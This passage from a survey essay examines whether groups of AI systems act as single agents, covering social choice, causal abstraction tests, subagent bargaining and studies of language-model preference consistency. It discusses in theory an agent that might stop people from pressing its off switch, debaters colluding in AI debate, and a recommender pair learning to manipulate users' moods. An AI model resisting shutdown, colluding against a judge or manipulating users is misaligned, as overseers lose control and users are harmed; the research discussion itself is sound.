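| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority opinions are inconsistent with one another, even though each judge's own opinions are consistent. If the court votes directly on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If it votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results, the defendant loses.

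Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma and shows that it extends well beyond courts. In one of his cases, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They will do so if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and so opposes the sacrifice, but two of the three accept each premise. If the group reasons from the majority view on each premise, it will make a sacrifice that every member opposes. Similarly, three AI reviewers that voted separately on whether a new model was safe, useful and cheap enough could approve a release that each of them would have refused.

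The problem also arises over time. A group that has decided many questions by majority vote will eventually face one whose answer follows from its earlier decisions. It can follow the present majority and risk contradicting itself, or stay consistent and overrule the majority. Requiring unanimity would avoid this choice but leave many urgent questions undecided. Pettit argues that groups with a common purpose have to choose consistency, which he calls "collectivizing reason", and that this makes them agents in their own right.

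If Pettit is right, someone who inspected the goals and beliefs of every system in an organisation could still fail to find those of the organisation. But members often have more control over the result than his examples suggest. Judge A, who thinks the defendant should win, can vote "no" on whether there was a contract. Two judges then deny that there was a contract, so the defendant wins. An observer who treated the court as a single mind would see that its view of the contract had changed, but not why. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and finds no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that theories of how to combine judgements are about designing institutions and do not show that group minds exist.

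A more practical limit for AI ecosystems is that the dilemma only arises for groups that make collective decisions and have some reason to keep them consistent. Laboratories and standards bodies do this, but a market doesn't, since nobody makes decisions on its behalf or holds it to earlier ones. The pressure Pettit describes could therefore unify individual organisations in an ecosystem without unifying the ecosystem as a whole.

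### A test based on interventions

List's criterion depends on judging which explanations are indispensable, and people can disagree about that for a long time. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a more exact criterion. Roughly, a group is an agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with a single goal-directed chooser correctly predicts how the group responds when someone changes its circumstances.

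The researchers start with a detailed causal model, which lists the relevant variables and the rule that sets each one. Some of the rules are members' policies, and these can depend on the other rules, as a shop's pricing policy depends on how its customers react to prices. A member is an agent with utility function U if, whatever the other rules are, it adopts a policy that maximizes its expected U under those rules. By this definition alone, any member would count as an agent with a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other rules.

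The next step is to build a second, simpler model in which a single chooser replaces the group. Two translations connect the models. One, τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P(τ(outcome) after y in the detailed model) = P(outcome after ω(y) in the simple model).

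Intervening first and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then intervening. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every setting of the rules in the simple model corresponds to some intervention on the detailed one. The group is a collective agent if the single chooser in such a model is an agent.

This meets one of Kulveit's demands, that a theory should represent groups and their members as the same kind of object. He also wants to describe conflicts between levels, such as when a group gains agency at its members' expense. The test does not yet provide a theory of these conflicts.

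Actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning, show how the test works. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is a high prediction from the critic and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction, so neither has the goal of getting reward.

The simplest case has two actions and two possible states of the world. Suppose state 1 follows action 0 with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.7, and the chance of reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. An accurate critic predicts 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 for action 0 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If we swap the two states' chances of reward, the critic's predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. A model with one agent whose only goal is reward predicts both choices. Jørgensen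 and colleagues prove that this model predicts the actor's choice for all values of these probabilities, and that it is a strong abstraction of the two-part system.

The result resolves a puzzle about incentives. A standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to influence the state of the world, but the pair does because the state determines the reward. If the system recommends videos and the reward is viewing time, for example, the state might be the viewer's mood. The pair would then learn to change that mood even though neither component has a goal about it, so auditing each component's goals separately would not reveal this incentive.

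Two systems can have the same goal without being one agent. In another of the paper's examples, two systems share a utility function that gives 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they choose differently. If each expects the other to choose 0, choosing 0 is best for both, and they can keep doing so indefinitely. A single agent would never choose that combination. The pair therefore fails the test, because the one-agent model predicts only one of its two possible outcomes. The pair passes if each system chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. Similarly, the ninety skippers looking for the missing child may or may not search as one agent would, depending on how they take account of one another.

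### When fixed rules rule out a group agent

By Proposition 16 of the same paper, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. First, the one-chooser model is a strong abstraction. Second, every part of the group follows a rule that doesn't depend on the rules the rest of the world follows. Third, the translation never merges two different observations by the group into one in the simple model.

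The proof starts with any two settings of the world around the single chooser. Because the abstraction is strong, an experimenter can produce both in the detailed model. The parts have fixed rules, so they respond to the same observations the same way in both settings. No observations have merged in translation, so the single chooser also responds the same way in both. Its policy therefore never differs between settings, which makes it trivial by definition.

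The condition on observations prevents us from mistaking a change in inputs for a change in policy. For example, a help desk might consist of fixed programs that pass urgent legal questions to a lawyer and answer routine ones from a template. If the simple model records both kinds as "legal question", a rise in urgent questions will look like a new policy of using lawyers more often, although no rule has changed.

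This supports Drexler's claim about fixed functions. A translation program responds to each sentence it receives, but neither it nor a network of such programs adopts a new rule because another system has adopted one. This guarantee is limited, because a system with a fixed rule can still change its behavior in response to others. For example, a language model with fixed parameters can work faster after reading that its partner now values speed over accuracy. Its rule for turning text into actions has not changed, so an analyst who treats the message as an observation could apply the theorem to it, even though it is adapting in every practical sense. Developers also keep replacing their models in response to what competitors do, so few parts of the AI industry follow fixed rules over a year.

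Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help show that safety schemes work as intended. In AI debate, for instance, two systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth, and the scheme can fail if they collude. Applying the theorem to debate would require showing that the debaters could not adapt to each other.

### Degrees of agency in a simulated vote

Real groups rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so the researchers also measured how closely some simulated groups matched one. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, ranging from 99 to 412 per country. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gets utility a·q − b·q² − d·Q², where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total for all five, and a, b and d vary by citizen. Pollution at home therefore brings benefits that eventually level off, while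 total pollution harms everyone. The simulation finds an equilibrium, in which no country would vote differently given what the others do.

The researchers then intervened by lowering citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They wanted to know whether a model with five choosers, one per country, could predict the new pollution levels. In this model each country has a utility function of the same form as a citizen's, and a neural network learns how changes in citizens' preferences alter the country's. The researchers fitted it to 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 new ones, comparing it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention. The errors, summed over the five countries, were as follows:

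| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the VCG rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country picks the pollution level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as the individual functions, so the country is exactly an agent in this case, and the remaining error comes from the neural network's approximation. The researchers acknowledge that the rule is unrealistic and use it mainly to check their method.

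The result for the median vote is more informative. The middle proposal wins and nobody computes a common utility function, yet treating the country as an agent removes almost nine tenths of the error. But the voters' problem is easy, because they decide only one quantity, and each citizen has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Under these conditions, majority preferences cannot form a cycle like the one in the skippers' assembly. Countries that voted on several issues at once might look much less like agents.

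Under the random dictator rule, one citizen, drawn by lot, decides for the whole country. The country has only one goal at any moment, but the one-agent model still does worse than the baseline because the goal changes with each draw. An observer who knew the result of the lottery could predict the country's decisions very well, so how much agency a group appears to have depends partly on what the observer can know about it. To count as one agent, a group also needs a goal that lasts through the changes the observer wants to predict.

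The test's general definition barely specifies how an intervention on the members may translate into a new goal for the group, and the 500 new interventions guard against this weakness. If an analyst could choose the translation after seeing the results, almost any behaviour would pass again, because the analyst could explain each surprise as a change in the group's goal. To support a claim that a network of AI systems is an agent, an analyst therefore needs to fix the translation in advance and test it on interventions that nobody used to construct it.

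The simulation's equations also imply that the five competing countries can together act like a single agent with a goal that none of them has. Suppose each country has the utility function A·q − B·q² − D·Q², with its own A and B but the same D, and ignores the damage it does to the other four. Their combined behaviour is then exactly what a single agent would choose if it maximised the sum of all five countries' benefits, A·q − B·q², minus D·Q². That agent counts the damage to one country only, whereas the countries' true total utility subtracts 5D·Q², because all five suffer the damage.

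Game theorists call situations like this potential games, and the two firms that withheld their fault records are in one too. Each firm gains 1 by withholding whatever the other does, so the pair acts like one agent whose goal is to withhold as much as possible. Drexler's argument from missed Pareto improvements therefore has a gap, because a group can produce bad outcomes for its members and still maximise something. Knowing what it maximises can even let us predict correctly how it will respond to some changes.

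This kind of unity is shallow, because the group stops acting like one agent when its members get new options. Suppose one country could, at a small cost, teach another to get more benefit from each tonne of pollution. A single agent with the goal just described would pay for the lesson if the other country's extra benefit exceeded the cost. The first country would refuse, because it would bear the cost, gain nothing and suffer from any extra pollution. The fear of advanced AI is largely about agents that find new ways to achieve their goals, so a one-agent model that predicts only how a group responds to higher taxes gives little reason for that fear. There would be stronger evidence that a group is one agent if its members took up new opportunities that served the supposed common goal at their own expense.

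### Shared abilities and shared goals

A group can also become much more capable than any of its members without acquiring a goal. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of systems that are not generally intelligent on their own. The paper calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

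Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a financial report. One agent receives the job and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, a fourth writes and runs code to look for trends, and the first puts the results together. The group can produce a report that no member could produce alone. They expect such groups to have an economic advantage, because the most capable models cost too much for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Common protocols let agents find and call on one another, and a better system for distributing work could make the network much more capable quite suddenly. People might also belong to the network, doing narrow tasks that the agents could not.

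Part of the hypothesis is out of date, since a single general model can now do all the jobs in that example. But the argument about cost still applies, and a network of general models may still do things that none of them could do alone.

A patchwork could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, because there would be no single new system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for a network that routinely solves problems that none of its members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best teams complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate and look for stable, closely connected clusters, which the researchers call "intelligence cores". Mapping these connections would be harder than mapping a human social network, since agents can disappear,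 return, copy themselves or work through proxies.

These signs mostly concern ability. A closely connected cluster shows which agents often work together, but they may have separate goals. Banks that settle payments with one another every day form such a cluster, though each seeks its own profit. Mapping communication could also miss members that act alike without exchanging messages, for instance because they share a base model. The paper's advice on monitoring adds one sign more closely related to goals, a sudden jump in ability that coincides with closer coordination and a build-up of resources. Even that could come from many firms expanding for separate reasons.

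Intervening would give more evidence. If someone disables the agent that reads filings, the first agent will look for a replacement. If the client asks about debt instead of revenue, the searching, reading and analysis will all change to match. A model with one chooser that wants to deliver the report predicts all this, so the team is a group agent whose goal is limited to the job, for as long as the job lasts. If the same agents instead sold their services separately to thousands of clients, a failure of the reading agent would raise the price of reading filings, and other agents would take up the work because it paid better. The market would keep much of the team's ability, but no one could predict what all the agents would do from one client's goal.

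Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, distinguish two forms of organisation through which groups of AI systems might become superintelligent. One is a group agent, such as a fully automated corporation, whose goals may differ from those of its members. The other is an economy of agents coordinated by prices and auctions. They suggest that specialisation will force agents to cooperate, and that this may easily lead to group agency. But specialisation alone needn't produce a group agent, since people in a market economy are extremely specialised and coordinate mostly by buying and selling.

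Their point about communication is a better reason to expect larger group agents. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because no chief executive can talk with a hundred thousand employees. An AI chief executive might be able to, so an automated corporation could grow much larger than a human one and still follow a single plan. Genewein and colleagues leave open which form will prevail when. That will depend partly on whether the members of an economy find it worthwhile to give up their separate plans.

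## How bargaining can turn many goals into one

Members of an economy have a reason to give up their separate plans if a deal would leave them all better off. People disagree about how far such deals go. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher and one of the main participants in the dispute, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a group can be efficient without having a single goal. By 2023 he thought that an efficient group would bargain its way to a single goal.

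### A committee whose members can each say no

In Wentworth's 2019 example, a two-member committee can change its pizza only by unanimous agreement. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Whether they have a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza, they keep it, because one of them always vetoes the swap. Both would accept a pizza with both toppings.

A clever trader could drain money from Omohundro's traveller, but not from this committee. The committee accepts a swap only if it leaves neither member worse off, so no series of swaps can take it back to where it started with less money. But the committee has no utility function, because its preferences are incomplete. Suppose it has the mushroom pizza and would refuse to swap it for a pepperoni one, with or without a free drink. If each refusal meant that the two options were equally good, pepperoni with the drink and pepperoni without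 it would both be as good as mushroom, and so as good as each other, even though both members want the drink.

Conversely, Wentworth argued that any preferences over a finite list of options, as long as they contain no cycles, match the choices of some committee of this kind with enough members. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell whether they come from a single agent that leaves some options unranked or from a committee whose members each rank every option.

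A market resembles a very large committee, because traders swap only when both agree. What the market as a whole will accept depends on who is rich. It may give up chips for electricity when firms short of electricity hold most of the money, but refuse the same offer once that money has passed to firms short of chips. The traders never agree to restore an earlier distribution of wealth, so the market's preferences depend on its history.

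Committees with vetoes were a problem for Omohundro's view that competition pushes groups towards becoming complete agents, because competition weeds out systems that others can exploit, and nobody can exploit such a committee.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that such a committee still passes up sure gains. Suppose an outsider offers two trades to a market made up of Alice and Bob. Alice vetoes the first, in which she would lose one pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. Bob vetoes the second, in which Alice would gain three peppers and he would lose two mushrooms. If they had accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would have as many mushrooms as before. Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them with one more than they started with. Soares expected people who were smart and wanted peppers to find a way to do this.

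### Two people and a pizza

The objection persuaded Wentworth. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit it to Soares and work it out for a pizza that the two of them have to share. Their utilities are as follows:

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David get three chances to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new pizza. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and the two blocked swaps together would have taken them from mushroom to pepperoni.

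So they sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both gain from this depends on how often each swap is offered. If swaps of anchovy for pepperoni were offered far more often than swaps of mushroom for anchovy, David would lose a lot of anchovy pizza and get little back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. Each person gives up his veto with some probability, and they choose the two probabilities so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same. The contract then only turns some mushroom into pepperoni, which both want.

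A calculation shows how this works. Suppose they start with cheese, and each of the three offers is equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni or sausage. Out of 64 evenings, they can expect to end up with each topping this many times:

| Final pizza | No contract | Both give up their vetoes | John gives up his, David gives up his with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
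| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Without a contract, John and David each have an average utility of 3.23. The random contract moves three evenings from mushroom to pepperoni, leaves anchovy at nine, and raises both averages to 3.28. If both instead give up their vetoes for certain, John averages 3.34 and David 3.25, which is only slightly more than David gets without a contract.

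If David wins the draw and keeps his veto, the pair still won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy. But both toppings then rank above mushroom and below sausage, so a utility function can give them the same number. This works only because the list of pizzas is short. Adding a pepperoni pizza with a free drink would bring back the old problem, and the pair would need another deal.

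### From unclaimed gains to one utility function

Wentworth and Lorell make a general claim about systems that move among a finite number of states and accept a move only if they prefer the new state. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the system prefers some state B to some state A but has no preference between either of them and a third state C. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

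Whenever this happens, the system can add a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. The first makes C more common, and the second makes it less common. If setting both probabilities to 1 would make C rarer than before, the system lowers the second until C is as common as it was, and if it would make C more common, the system lowers the first instead. The net effect is a shift from A to B, which is an improvement by the system's original preferences.

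A system with strongly incomplete preferences therefore has an unclaimed gain. If no such gains are left, the states sort into tiers, with no preferences between states in the same tier. If the system prefers one state in a tier to one state in another, it must prefer every state in the first tier to every state in the second, since any exception would create a new trio like mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. Numbering the tiers from worst to best gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group will keep making contracts until it behaves as a single utility maximiser, unless bargaining breaks down.

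The argument doesn't establish a full von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, because it ranks states but doesn't show that the group's choices between gambles satisfy independence. It also doesn't determine which goal the group will end up with. If John always gives up his veto in the example above, he gains as long as David gives up his with a probability above 5/12, and David gains at any probability. Between 5/12 and 1, John prefers a higher probability and David prefers a lower one, and each probability leads to a different mixture of their rankings.

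### What such a deal requires

After the draw, John would do better to break his promise whenever someone offers anchovy for mushroom. So the contract has to bind him, and how AI systems could bind one another is a separate question. Enforcing such a contract is hardest when the result is irreversible. Two castaways could agree to draw lots for the only seat on a rescue boat, but the loser would have little reason to honour the result.

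Both people must also have similar beliefs about future offers. If John expected very few chances to get pepperoni, he might demand a higher probability than David would accept. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people with different beliefs could add bets or insurance to the contract, though they don't work out how.

Wentworth and Lorell also point out an oddity in their example, which is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a sensible pair would take a mushroom pizza that neither wanted to eat, to trade later. Its value would depend on how much time was left and what they had learned about the vegetarians. Wentworth and Lorell think the argument survives if the contract specifies a policy for responding to such changes instead of a fixed ranking. They also note that shortsighted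 traders make sense if someone with more foresight, such as a designer, chose their preferences beforehand. Evolution or a training process could have a similar effect.

Finally, the bargaining has to succeed. John and David know each other's utilities, but most negotiators don't, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much a concession would hurt them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Contracts also take time and money to write. This hardly matters with two people and five pizzas, but an industry with thousands of members would have a huge number of bargains to reach. AI systems may be able to bargain with much less time and money than people, which would let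 them reach more of these bargains.

### Choosing well with incomplete preferences

The argument matters for AI safety. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed building AI systems that have no preference between shutting down sooner and later, so that they wouldn't use resources to influence whether people press the off switch. If capable systems tend to complete their preferences, these systems may develop a preference about when they shut down.

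Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, the shortsighted veto. An agent can instead plan ahead and never settle for something worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has mushroom and knows that taking anchovy now will let it get pepperoni later, it takes the anchovy. Such an agent avoids dominated choices, which would leave it with something it likes less than another outcome it could have had. But it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni when nothing else depends on the choice.

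Thornley used this to pose a dilemma for the other side. If an agent sees the loss coming, it can avoid it by planning, without changing its preferences. If it doesn't, it never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. A designer with more foresight might complete the agent's preferences for it, but could also choose to leave them incomplete.

Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. An agent with a mushroom pizza has to decide whether to trade it for anchovy before it knows whether anyone will offer pepperoni. Thornley thought the rule could handle this, because the agent can treat "anchovy, with some chance of pepperoni later" as a single option, and it may have no preference between that and mushroom. People's preferences have similar gaps. Someone who can't decide between careers in accountancy and music would probably still be undecided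 if choosing music came with a tiny chance of ending up in the same accountancy job with a dollar more in pay.

Sami Petersen formalized these ideas further in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Petersen's rule, an agent compares whole plans and rules out any that is worse than another available plan. It can pick freely among the rest, as long as it never switches to something worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule avoids dominated plans, even under uncertainty, without completing its preferences.

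Both sides reject the plan of always using the veto. Petersen's rule forbids it because, in the calculation above, John and David both do better if neither uses his veto. The dispute is about what replaces the veto. Wentworth replied that Petersen's agent does all its completing at the start, because once it picks a plan, it acts as if it had the complete preferences that fit the plan. With the off switch, it might pick a plan in which nobody presses the switch and then stop people from pressing it, which is what Thornley wanted to prevent.

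Petersen thought this confused what an agent happens to do with what it prefers. If a mule that can't compare hay with water walks towards the hay, anyone watching can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay. It may choose water tomorrow. Petersen added that Thornley's full proposal places further conditions on the agent to keep it from interfering with the switch.

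New options can narrow an agent's freedom, but Petersen proved a limit to this. Suppose the options fall into classes, such as bales of hay and buckets of water, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. If unforeseen options keep appearing, the agent may have to rule some out, but it is always free to choose between at least one option from each class. The proof covers agents that face no chance events, and Petersen left the combination of unforeseen options and chance events for later work.

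Petersen noted in passing that a single agent with incomplete preferences differs from a group of members who negotiate, and for an ecosystem this may be the more important point. A single agent can adopt Petersen's rule by itself, but a group can follow it only if John lets the anchovy pizza in and relies on David to let it go again, which takes much the same agreement as the original contract. Thornley and Petersen have shown that efficiency doesn't logically require a complete ranking, but they haven't shown that a group can be efficient without its members committing to a common plan. Once they commit, outsiders may find the group about as hard to divert as a single agent.

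### Does incoherence give anyone a reason to change?

The AI researcher Katja Grace has questioned an assumption behind most of these arguments. Someone with circular preferences, like Omohundro's traveller, pays to end up back at the start. But they liked every swap along the way, so it isn't obvious why they should judge their preferences by the lost money rather than by the swaps.

Grace also considers someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. By combining the two exchange rates, this person can reach almost any quantity of apples and dollars through swaps they don't mind, so they are in effect indifferent to everything in that range. Becoming more coherent and becoming less coherent would then both be improvements by their own standards. Grace thinks people do tend to become more coherent over time, and asks for an explanation that would also apply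 to unfamiliar AI minds.

A group can often answer Grace's question by appealing to its members' own rankings, which a confused individual can't do. John and David each have a consistent ranking, and the contract is an improvement by both. Even the skippers whose majority votes were circular could each see, by their own ranking, that continuing to pay for plans they then abandoned was a waste. The question is harder for a single AI system with circular preferences, since it may have no consistent parts to appeal to.

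### What economists say about markets with one goal

In economics, a representative agent is an imaginary agent whose choices match those of a whole market. Macroeconomists often simplify a model by letting one typical household stand in for all the others. But in general, there is no guarantee that a real market behaves like one agent. W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that the division of income has no effect on total demand only if everyone, rich or poor, would spend an extra dollar in the same way. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, even if every buyer is perfectly rational.

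These results seem to support Wentworth's earlier view, but a 1960 result by Takashi Negishi supports the later one. Negishi showed that, under standard assumptions, a competitive market reaches the outcome that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weights that depend on their wealth. If people with the same beliefs could insure against every possible event, the weights would be fixed when they signed the contracts, and so would the market's goal. Without that insurance, each lucky or unlucky event shifts wealth, which changes the weights and therefore the goal. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same connection in its alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

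Wentworth and Lorell argue that if a market has no representative agent, its members are missing out on gains, and someone could get rich by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share. They compare this to ordinary financial engineering, and much of finance does consist of selling insurance that didn't exist before. But many risks remain uninsured even though there has long been money to be made by insuring them, which suggests that the obstacles are large. An AI industry would start with the same obstacles, but its members might be better at removing them.

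### Do more capable models have more consistent goals?

John and David each had a utility function before they began to bargain, but it is less clear that AI systems have one. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models with 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two states it preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers and checked how well it predicted choices they had left out of the fit.

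This worked better for larger models. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios formed a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. More capable models also had more similar utilities.

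The method can't easily detect the incomplete preferences that Wentworth and Thornley discuss, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't decline to swap. Mazeika and colleagues took decisiveness as a sign of completeness. A more direct test would find two options that a model chooses about equally often, add a small bonus to one, and check whether the model then consistently chooses that one. If it didn't, its preferences would have a gap like the pizza committee's.

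Later studies confirm part of the finding. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports nearly perfect completeness for most models in choices between investment portfolios. But the models failed another standard test of consistency, which requires that adding a third option not change how someone compares the first two.

Chawla, Thompson and Young's *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) looks more closely at the remaining inconsistencies. The researchers gave seven open-weight models every pair from each of four lists of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. Two lists had correct answers (the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes), and two called for judgement (which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit). They tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the answers.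 If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, such a ranking implies that it picks A over C at least 80% of the time. Picking A over C only 60% of the time would break this rule without creating a cycle, so a model could pass Mazeika and colleagues' test for cycles and fail this one.

The models broke the rule much more often than noise could explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better, much as the skippers' three consistent rankings produced a circular majority. Chawla and colleagues suggest thinking of a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0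 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

If they are right, the question of whether many goals become one also applies within a single model. But one model also needed nearly five rankings for the populations of cities, which have only one correct order and hardly involve values. Some of the rankings may therefore reflect different ways of guessing rather than different goals.

Consistent choices may also have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first repeated the earlier method on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The model had ranked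 some of these outcomes high and others low.

Across 8,400 pairs of entries, judges who didn't know which was which preferred the one written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no different from chance. The models could have done better, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Their work was worse when the outcome was harmful, so they did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. A ranking that predicts how a model answers questions about outcomes, but not how well the model works for those outcomes, is weak evidence that the model is an agent.

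In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues studied coherence by looking at models' mistakes. They divided a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes. If the right answer is 10 and a model always gives 13, its average squared error is 9, all from bias. If it gives 7 half the time and 13 the other half, the error is still 9, but all from variance. They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

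Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

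Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the argument switches between the technical measure and the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A model that nearly always succeeds, and fails only through rare random slips, would score as almost completely incoherent on the technical measure while pursuing its goal very effectively. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results would also fit an explanation unrelated to the particular models tested. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they studied tasks with clear targets, and that bias could dominate if developers trained a model on the wrong target.

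These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who measured whether a model ranks outcomes consistently when asked. This study measured whether a model's mistakes on a task repeat themselves. A model's rankings could become more consistent while its mistakes become less so, just as a chess player can want to win every game and still blunder unpredictably in the long ones. A lasting goal would involve working towards an outcome over a long period. Neither study shows that a model will do this for the outcomes it ranks highly, and Zhou and Ackerman's result is a reason to doubt that today's models do.

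These experiments all tested models one at a time, but Hägele and colleagues also averaged several of o4-mini's attempts at the same question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. A laboratory that combines the answers of many copies of one model can therefore act more consistently than any single copy, without any bargaining, and the errors that remain will be the ones the copies share. Averaging works best for questions, because copies that act in the world often can't undo a step to average it with others.

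## Whether members who disagree about facts can share one goal

John and David could write their contract because they expected the same offers of pizza. Members of an AI industry would often disagree about facts as well as about what they want. One developer might expect a new training method to work while its partner doubts it, and they might still disagree after seeing each other's evidence. We can start with members who agree about the facts, because economists know exactly what form their common goal must take.

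### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members assign the same probabilities to everything. He assumed that each member's preferences between gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that the group's preferences meet them too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

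U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

Here uᵢ(x) is member i's utility from outcome x, and the weights aᵢ and the number b are constants. The weights can all be positive if the group also prefers any option that some members prefer and no member opposes.

The assumption about indifference makes the group's utility depend only on the members' utilities. For each member and for the group, a fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes has an expected utility halfway between the utilities of those outcomes. So whenever every member's utility is halfway between its values for two outcomes, the group's must be too, and the same reasoning applies to any other odds. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, meets this requirement.

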